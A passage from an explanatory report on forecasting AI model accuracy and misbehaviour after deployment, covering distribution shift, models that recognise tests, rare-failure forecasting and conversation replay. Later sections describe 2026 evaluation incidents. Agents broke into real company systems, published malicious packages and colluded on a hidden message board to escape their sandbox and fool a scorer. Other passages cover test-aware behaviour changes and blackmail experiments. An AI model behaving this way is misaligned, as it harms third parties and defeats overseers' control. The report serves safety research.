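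*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in the training labels, combined with irrelevant features in the inputs, can also turn a positive correlation negative.

Even when models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on new data overall, the pattern can fail for some groups of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an algorithm to search for such groups and found them in widely used benchmarks. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, although their average accuracy there was high. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone.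 These findings don't show how often a typical group of patients is affected, because an algorithm that searches for failures will find some that a user wouldn't have thought to look for.

### Results on language models

Language models have followed similar lines in some experiments. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), researchers took language models pretrained on different text collections and trained them further to answer questions. The models all fell on one accuracy line, and the agreement line had nearly the same slope and intercept. The researchers also tested image models on corrupted ImageNet pictures. The agreement method was off by about 15% of the true accuracy on average for these, even after the researchers removed the corruptions on which agreement was poorly correlated.

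In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, where loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct text. Changing the pretraining data changed this relationship, while changing the model's size or architecture generally had little effect. A line fitted to the losses of models trained on one collection of text is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on another.

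A model's confidence can also be a misleading guide to its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) examines copies of a model saved during training. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the correct output. On familiar data it tracked performance closely, with a correlation of −0.94, but on shifted data the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. The models had become more confident without becoming more accurate, and each confident mistake raised perplexity sharply.

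Checking whether a model's answers agree with one another may give a better measure of confidence. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), researchers calibrated such a measure on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested it in another. The average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.08, compared with 0.14 when confidence was based on the model's own word probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that the method's formal guarantee no longer holds when the languages change.

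Another proposed signal is the spread of a model's internal representations. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) finds that this spread rises with the share of questions a model answers correctly, and calls it a reliable signal even under a substantial shift. The evidence is less convincing for the smallest model, whose spread fell only from 0.194 on a set of questions it got entirely right to 0.190 on a set it got 30% right, with a standard error of about 0.002 on each. For the largest model tested, the spread fell clearly, from 0.089 to 0.076. But the levels differ so much between models that anyone using the signal would have to calibrate it for each one.

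When nobody can label the answers, developers can ask a second language model to judge them. Suppose the judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and approves 55% of the answers in a new setting. Then the true accuracy $A$ satisfies $0.9A+0.2(1-A)=0.55$, which gives $A=50\%$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows in simulations that this kind of correction stays unbiased when the true accuracy changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same, which is the label-shift assumption applied to the judge. The correction fails if the new answers are also harder to judge.

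Text can also leave out what has changed. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers variables that affect the right answer but that a model can't capture from the text. It sets a worst-case limit on performance, given an assumption about how strong the effect of the missing variables could be. Such a limit is a more modest aim than a single estimate and fits the impossibility argument better.

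All these experiments assume that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, which may not be true of language models that recognise tests.

### Predictions or regularities of the chosen datasets

The label-free methods predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, and researchers then compare the prediction with the true accuracy. This is a stricter test than any applied to Waymo's recall filings or Epic's range of accuracies. It is unclear whether the errors would stay small in an environment that the researchers had not chosen.

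Testing thousands of models provides little evidence about whether a forecast will hold in a new environment, because the relevant sample size is the number of environments. Baek and colleagues report errors for ten shifts in their main comparison. Six are variants of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and agreement followed a line on all of them. The other four come from WILDS, and the pattern failed on two of those. The ten shifts are not a random sample of those that users meet, and the two failures are among the more realistic ones. Even if the sample were random, two failures in ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere from 3% to 56%.

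The threshold method has had close to an independent test. Garg and colleagues tested it on four WILDS datasets and found errors between 1.6 and about 7 points. Baek and colleagues later tested it on two others, the tumour and wildlife images, and found errors of about 12 points on each. They also used more weak models, for which the method does badly, so the datasets may not fully explain the larger errors. Still, anyone who relied on the original figures would have been far too confident in the method.

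Later studies find the same unevenness:

- *ALSA* (2025) proposes a newer estimator and reports that each older method it tested was off by more than 10% on at least one dataset. The new estimator stayed below that limit, but on datasets its developers had selected.
- *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that agreement ranked models almost perfectly on images of cells, with a rank correlation of 0.98, although the models' confidence was badly wrong there. A correct ranking helps a buyer choose between models but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough.
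- *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measures how many new radar images resemble the training images inside the model. Across 50 models, this share was significantly correlated with accuracy on only one of four datasets.

The choice of datasets may even explain much of the original regularity. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many benchmarks contain no harmful change in misleading clues. On such benchmarks, better models do better on both the original and the new data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, similarly challenge the assumption in question answering that results on shifted test sets reflect possible failures in real use.

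The successful experiments did predict accuracy on new data, but only under mild shifts, and no one knows how far a shift can go before the predictions fail. If researchers imitated CIFAR-10 a third time, models' accuracy on the new test set would very probably again be linearly related to their accuracy on the original. For a new hospital or country, the results support using the estimates to decide where to collect labels first. A modest number of labels is then more useful than a better estimator. With 400 randomly chosen labelled examples from the new environment, a user can measure accuracy to within about 5 points at 95% confidence, without assuming anything about the kind of shift.

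### The four questions

In these experiments the researchers choose the shift, so they usually know what has changed, such as the staining at the tumour hospital or the camera positions. But if Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right, many benchmarks leave out changes in misleading clues, which are the shifts that reduce accuracy most.

Researchers have measured how these shifts affect accuracy more thoroughly than anyone measured how cold affects O-rings or how new cities affect robotaxis. However, they have tested many models in fairly few environments, and they have measured mistakes rather than harm.

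Researchers understand part of the mechanism. The theory of random shifts correctly implied that the shape of the noise would matter. Nobody can yet calculate the slope of the line from a description of a new environment, or fully explain the match between agreement and accuracy.

This research does best on the last question, because it produces numerical predictions and reports their errors. Its weakness is that the researchers already had the correct answers when they chose their datasets. A more demanding test would be to publish an estimate of a model's accuracy in a new environment, with a margin of error, before anyone labels the data from that environment.

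## Language models: from test results to behaviour in use

The image models in those experiments each had one task and no way of noticing that they were in a test. A general-purpose language model responds to text with text, and people use the same model for homework, contracts, programming and companionship. Its developer usually tests it on hundreds or thousands of prompts before release, after which the public writes the prompts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

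A language model's operating environment includes its users and their requests, the instructions a company puts before every conversation, and any tools the model can use, such as a web browser. It also includes the length of each conversation and the total number of queries. Any of these can change the rate of harm even if the model stays the same. For example, an answer about drug doses can help a nurse but endanger somebody in despair. In a long task, each step may be permissible even though the sequence leads to harm, so OpenAI writes that safety also requires asking what outcome the steps are leading to.

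Going from testing to use changes most of these conditions at once. Testers often choose prompts that are difficult or likely to cause a failure, whereas most users want help with something.

### An operational design domain for a general model

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written in 2023 but not posted as a preprint until 2026, Heidy Khlaaf argues that the risk of a general model is "intractable" without a stated operational design domain (ODD), because the model has too many applications and each brings its own risks. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, since even a risk common to several uses can have different causes and consequences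 in each.

Her ODD has five headings. A law firm with a tool that summarises leases might fill them in like this:

| Heading | Entry for the lease tool |
|---|---|
| Application | Law: summaries of commercial leases in English |
| Users and others affected | Lawyers, who check each summary; the tenants and landlords in the leases |
| Vector (where a hazard can arise or spread) | Uploaded documents, the model, the screen that displays the summary |
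| Protected characteristics | Language, nationality and disability of the tenants |
| Assets | Confidential client files |

The firm can now ask answerable questions, such as how often the model omits a clause and how often the lawyer notices. Khlaaf rates each hazard by its probability and severity, but leaves the methods for finding the probability to later research. In the exposure formula's terms, her ODD lists the conditions $e$ but doesn't give $r(e)$ for any of them. Her headings also don't include conversation length or the number of queries, though organisations can add their own headings.

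The proposal is hard to apply to general models because companies sell them for open-ended use. A complete ODD for a chat assistant would exclude almost nothing people write about. Assessing the uses one by one would take 340 assessments to cover the 17 areas of application Khlaaf lists in ten languages, with and without web access. A narrow ODD avoids both problems, but the system then has to recognise requests that fall outside it, which some users will disguise. If a lawyer asks the lease tool about chest pain, for example, the tool needs to decline or refer the question elsewhere.

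The proposal therefore suits a company that builds a product for one purpose better than it suits the company that trained the model. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have trouble keeping track of all of a model's applications, which makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. A developer with many users can instead sample their real requests, which OpenAI has tried.

### Models that recognise a test

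Tests of language models are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from a test. It answered "yes" for about 99% or more of the transcripts from standard tests and for 5% of those from real conversations. The tests were recognisable from exam-style questions and other obvious features of their format.

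Measuring how often a model recognises a test is harder when nobody asks it. Researchers usually count how often it mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. GPT-5.2 did so in 27% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers don't want, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Training can also increase such awareness unintentionally. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose during an experimental training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a large increase after training that was meant to improve capabilities and included nothing to counter scheming.

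The worst case for a tester is a model that never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $q$ of the test runs and misbehaves at a rate $r$ in the others, the measured rate is $(1-q)\,r$. With $q$ at 27%, $r$ is only 1.4 times the measured rate. But a model may recognise tests without mentioning it, so $q$ could be higher, and at 99% $r$ would be 100 times the measured rate.

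How close real models come to this worst case is disputed. In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which contained material for blackmail. One of Anthropic's own models blackmailed more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real than in runs where it wrote that it was being tested. In its article on the experiments, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic calls the scenarios artificial and says it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

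A model's stated belief that it is being tested may not cause the behaviour. Suppose that in 50 of 100 runs a model decides on blackmail early in its reasoning, before any mention of a test. It then mentions a test in 5 of those runs and in 30 of the other 50. The model therefore blackmails in 5 of the 35 runs that mention a test (14%) and in 45 of the 65 that don't (69%), even though mentioning the test had no effect on its decision.

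To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change what the model believes, or at least what it writes. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted or removed sentences about being tested in the reasoning of eight openly available models, then let the models continue. Inserting the sentences a third of the way through hardly changed the answers on four sets of questions, about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. Inserting them at the start had more effect, and raised the share of noncommittal political answers by 11 percentage points. The researchers suspect that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the effects as small at most. However, the models tested rarely gave harmful answers anyway, so recognising a test could not have improved their answers much.

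Other experiments did find an effect:

- Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less frequent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* points out that some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may therefore come from models recognising the test.
- Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that stated awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* says this work, by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, also found that newer open models mention tests more often.
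- *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested.
- *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

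The last two results do not isolate the effect of recognition very well. A note about an evaluation also works as a request to behave carefully, and a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content might misbehave for that reason alone. Still, it is unlikely that all four results have explanations other than recognition.

The findings may conflict partly because they treat all recognition of being tested as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability" from "the user is testing my boundaries". One model complied with requests on the same safety benchmark 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned in the first way. If the two kinds of reasoning have large but opposite effects, experiments that pool them could find almost no effect.

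A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open models almost never mentioned a test in scenarios like Anthropic's. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to code only during evaluations. It sometimes added the annotation without mentioning an evaluation, so counting mentions would have missed those cases.

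Some models behave differently on some tests when they recognise that they are being tested, and there is no standard way to convert a test score into an estimate of how often a behaviour will occur in real use. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They also warn that evaluations miss risks from new uses, and that finding no problems doesn't mean the risk is low.

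### Failures too rare for a test

A test can also miss a failure because it is too small, even if its prompts are perfectly realistic. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 100,000 queries, independently each time. The chance of seeing this at least once in 1,000 tests is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1000}\approx1\%$$

A harmful behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries should happen about 100 times in 10 million uses. The rate of harm $R$ is the same in testing and in use, and only the number of queries differs. Testers would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.

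But testers can learn more from 1,000 queries than whether any reply was harmful. A rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every query carries that risk, or that one query in 1,000 carries a risk of 1% and the rest carry none. Collecting 500 replies to that one query would produce about five failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the risk of a single query its elicitation probability. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, uses the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger number:

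1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the share of replies that would show the behaviour. When the behaviour is one specific sentence, the model's own word probabilities give this share without any need to sample replies.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with $p$.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that among high scores $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, which is a straight line. Fit $a$ and $b$.
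4. The riskiest of $n$ queries should be at about the level that one query in $n$ exceeds. So set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score:

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

5. Convert the score back into a probability, $Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the tenth riskiest $10^{-8}$, with the others on the line between them. Then $a\approx-8.0$ and $b\approx-27.9$. For 100,000 queries, the score is about $-2.05$, and the forecast for the riskiest query is about $4\times10^{-4}$, or 1 in 2,400. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from $-8$ at 100 queries to $-6$ at 1,000, $-4.5$ at 10,000 and about $-3.4$ at 100,000. A model that looked safe at 1,000 queries can therefore be much less safe at 100,000, even though the model and the kind of query haven't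 changed.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used small samples of them to forecast what they would find in larger ones. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The researchers could check their forecasts against the larger samples, whereas Dalal and colleagues had to extend their O-ring curve to a temperature at which nobody could check it.

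The forecasts were less accurate over a wider range of sample sizes. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the misses were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these errors mistake one tiny probability for another, but a tiny probability matters when the number of queries is huge. A method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores did worse, underestimating the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it gives developers false confidence.

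Jones and colleagues tested increases in the number of queries of up to about a thousandfold, while popular models answer billions of queries. Their test queries and later queries came from the same source, so their results cover only a change in scale. In real use, attackers adapt their requests to whatever works. The method doesn't predict the effect of new users or tools, and testing more queries from the same source wouldn't change that.

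### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In December 2025, OpenAI described safety evaluations built from real conversations with its models. In a June 2026 paper, Williams and colleagues used this approach to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They take a conversation with the current model, remove the details that identify the user and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades thousands of these replies, and the share showing a given misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rate of misbehaviour in them with the forecast.

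The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows eight of these, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
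| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that the model would lie about its tools three times as often was a success, because it could not have been derived from the previous model's record. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall sharply, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the predicted level.

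Williams and colleagues had publicly registered their hypotheses and scoring rule in advance. One hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each rate stays the same as with the previous model. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better ($p=0.66$). They did better against estimates from OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, and were closer in 6 of the 9 categories that had both ($p=0.047$).

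Even that second result is weaker than it looks. The researchers filed their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released. Six weeks later, when the model was in use but they had not yet looked at its results, they filed new ones from an improved simulation. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors, and both corrections strengthened the competing estimates. The forecasts filed before the release did not clearly beat either set of competing estimates.

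Williams and colleagues point out that in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, their forecasts were closer than an assumption of no change. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and selecting those that did puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage. The comparison with standard tests is fairer. Of the 13 large changes over three releases where both methods applied, the replayed conversations gave the right direction for 12 and the standard tests for 7. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a warning of which problems will get worse is useful even if the predicted rates are off by a factor of two or three.

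To find the cause of the misses, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The simulation did not reproduce the real rates, as a faithful one would have. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Ariane 5's ground simulations had a similar fault, because they used software models instead of the real inertial units.

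The replays largely solve the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones, and mentioned being tested in only 0.007% of the replays.

### What past conversations leave out

The replayed conversations come from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, programming through OpenAI's Codex, and products that other companies build on the models, so a forecast based on them is weak evidence about those uses. The method also generates only one reply, so it can't show how a user and a new model influence each other over a long exchange.

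Users also change over time. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions rather than from users. Even so, a forecast that describes the new model perfectly can be wrong, because next month's conversations may not resemble last month's.

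Williams and colleagues measured this more directly by replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these older conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The difference is small given how much the use of language models changes in three years, which is encouraging for outside researchers, who can't see a company's private records. The result covers ordinary chat, and nobody has shown that it holds for models that carry out tasks with tools.

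Tool use is difficult to replay because the results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' results. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of similar tool use, another model trying to tell simulated sessions from real ones picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. That test used OpenAI employees' programming sessions, and a simulation that looks realistic to a model is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of behaviour in use.

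Replaying old conversations is still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Developers can search for such failures by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias afterwards, but a failure that requires a new tool may not occur in old conversations. OpenAI has also built tests from failures it observed in a model that works on long tasks, and reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. Because the tests are based on failures that have already happened, they help more with preventing a repeat than a first occurrence.

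### The four questions

Researchers have named the main features of a language model's environment, including the number of queries and whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Their lists are much less complete at a finer level of detail. For example, OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it appeared with GPT-5.1. Replaying old conversations would have revealed it before release, but OpenAI ran that check only afterwards.

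Researchers have measured the effect of scale over about a thousandfold increase, and misbehaviour in a filtered share of ChatGPT's traffic. Measurements conflict on how models' behaviour changes when they recognise a test, and few of these measurements come from the most widely used models. Almost all these figures are counts of bad replies rather than of people harmed. Bad replies differ greatly in the harm they do, from a false claim to have run a search, which may do none, to a single bad answer to a person in crisis, which may be fatal.

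The effect of scale is the best understood, because extreme-value theory explains why the riskiest queries should follow a line, provided that the queries keep coming from the same source. No comparable theory exists for the effect of a model recognising that it is being tested, and nobody can calculate from a description of a model and a test how much safer the model will appear in that test.

OpenAI published its numerical predictions for GPT-5.4 alongside the observed results, including a prediction that was off by a factor of 21. But so far its forecasts have only covered successive models in the same chat product, where assuming no change from one model to the next predicts about as well overall. A release that gives the model new tools or brings in a new kind of user would be a harder test, because assuming no change would be much less plausible and past conversations would be less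 representative of the new use.

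## AI agents whose test environment was connected to real systems

OpenAI's forecasts used simulated tools partly to keep unreleased models away from live systems. In 2026, models in several cybersecurity tests came into contact with live systems, in most cases without the testers' knowledge.

In such a test, an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to work through many steps on its own) tries to break into a simulated computer network. Often it has to find secret information, called the flag, on another machine. Testers switch off the classifiers that block dangerous activity in public versions, because they want to measure the most a model can do. This is reasonable as long as the agent can reach only simulated machines. In some tests that assumption was wrong because somebody had left a connection to real systems open, and in others because the agents opened one themselves.

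### A connection left open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs for similar behaviour. It found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests used an environment run by Irregular, a testing contractor. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

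In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, it found the real company online and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

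OpenAI (2026) describes a similar case at Irregular, in which a fictional name again matched a real domain. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other laboratories.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but Anthropic does not report how many of the runs had an open connection, so the risk when there is one can't be calculated. It would be 0.6% if 1,000 runs had an open connection and 6% if only 100 did. Anyone predicting the effect of another misconfigured test would need to know how many runs had one.

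The false statement about internet access made matters worse, because the models did harm partly by mistaking real systems for part of the test. This reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided the setting was staged, partly because the year on the machines was 2026.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. That is a fair account of how the test environment came to be connected to real systems, but a less convincing one of how Opus 4.7 behaved. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company's system was real, and continued. Only the research model stopped when it realised this.

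### Agents that changed what they could reach

OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but it let them install software from a shared server. The agents began leaving each other messages there. In July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server to reach the internet, and between the 11th and 13th they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the events in a technical report published that August.

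Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the message board, that about 700 joined the attack, and that together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information.

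Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 tasks (22%) made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more time to work.

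METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had found them, and they wanted to fool that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents were also wrong about their environment. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

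The repairs did not secure the test environment. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, and on 5 and 6 July it removed a shared login and blocked the weak points it had found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages and began using another flaw to reach the internet.

The environment had also changed the agents. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack while an earlier message board and accidental internet access existed. In some training tasks, that model earned rewards for using infrastructure that was off limits. OpenAI later found that probing of such infrastructure had become more frequent over part of the training.

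### Exposure that depends on the agent

In the driving example, a car does not cause the rain, so its exposure to wet roads can be estimated separately from how well it handles them. An agent that can open a connection partly determines its own exposure. For agent $a$, the exposure formula becomes

$$R_a=\sum_e p_a(e)\,r_a(e)$$

Replacing the agent can change both terms even if the test environment stays the same. A stronger agent may find a way out of an environment where a weaker agent's recorded exposure to the internet was zero. The $k$-fold limit used for the robotaxis can't cover a rise from zero.

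Communication between agents makes the problem much larger. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a connection. If they are truly isolated, the expected number of connected agents is 0.12. If the first agent to succeed can share its method with all the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{1200}\approx11\%$$

and a single success may connect all 1,200. The expected number is then as high as 136, over a thousand times the figure for isolated agents, although no agent has become more capable. Engineers who tested the environment with one agent at a time could measure the 1 in 10,000 correctly and still miss this.

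Risk estimates for such agents therefore can't assume that the environment will work as designed. A more cautious approach is to assume that the agent gets past one barrier and work out what it could then reach, which doesn't require knowing in advance what flaw would let it through.

### 122 runs with the internet switched on

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. It connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

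In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

The share of runs with an unsanctioned action is $\hat p=10/122=8.2\%$. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval, with $n=122$ and $z=1.96$:

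$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\approx 4.5\%\text{ to }14\%$$

This interval is too narrow because it treats the runs as independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort. If the 122 runs contain only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval widens to about 3% to 21%.

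The rate also varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, out of 43 it took part in (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 (3%), and the remaining five models accounted for none, out of 44. AISI would have obtained a different overall rate with a different mix of models.

None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI had asked the agents to attack a network, which few users do, and had not told them how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had also removed classifiers and other safeguards that the public versions of these models have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its public products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI measured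 a different behaviour on different tasks, so dividing the 8% rate by 100 would not give a rate for ordinary use.

### The same behaviour in a full simulation

In September AISI simulated the outside world as well, so that no agent could reach a live system, and again kept the classifiers off. It counted completed supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

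The figures of 8% in July and 29% in September do not show that misbehaviour rose, because the July figure covers any unsanctioned action and the September figure covers only completed attacks. The July attack on the open-source project would not have counted towards the September figure, because the maintainer rejected the code. The models and tasks also differed, and in a simulation the result depends on how easily the simulated developers are deceived.

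AISI's main reservation is that the model may have detected signs of the simulation and behaved differently, either more carefully or, like the models in Irregular's tests, less carefully.

Comparing the three models within the simulation is more reliable. Completing an attack there still takes skill as well as willingness, so GPT-5.5's score of zero may partly reflect a lack of ability.

AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Anthropic had thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may be true of Claude, but AISI's result is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

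OpenAI had reported when it released Astra that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Both findings can be correct, since one model may respect limits more often than another in ordinary programming but less often when the task is to attack something. Which of the two models is safer would then depend on the environment.

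### What the laboratories knew beforehand

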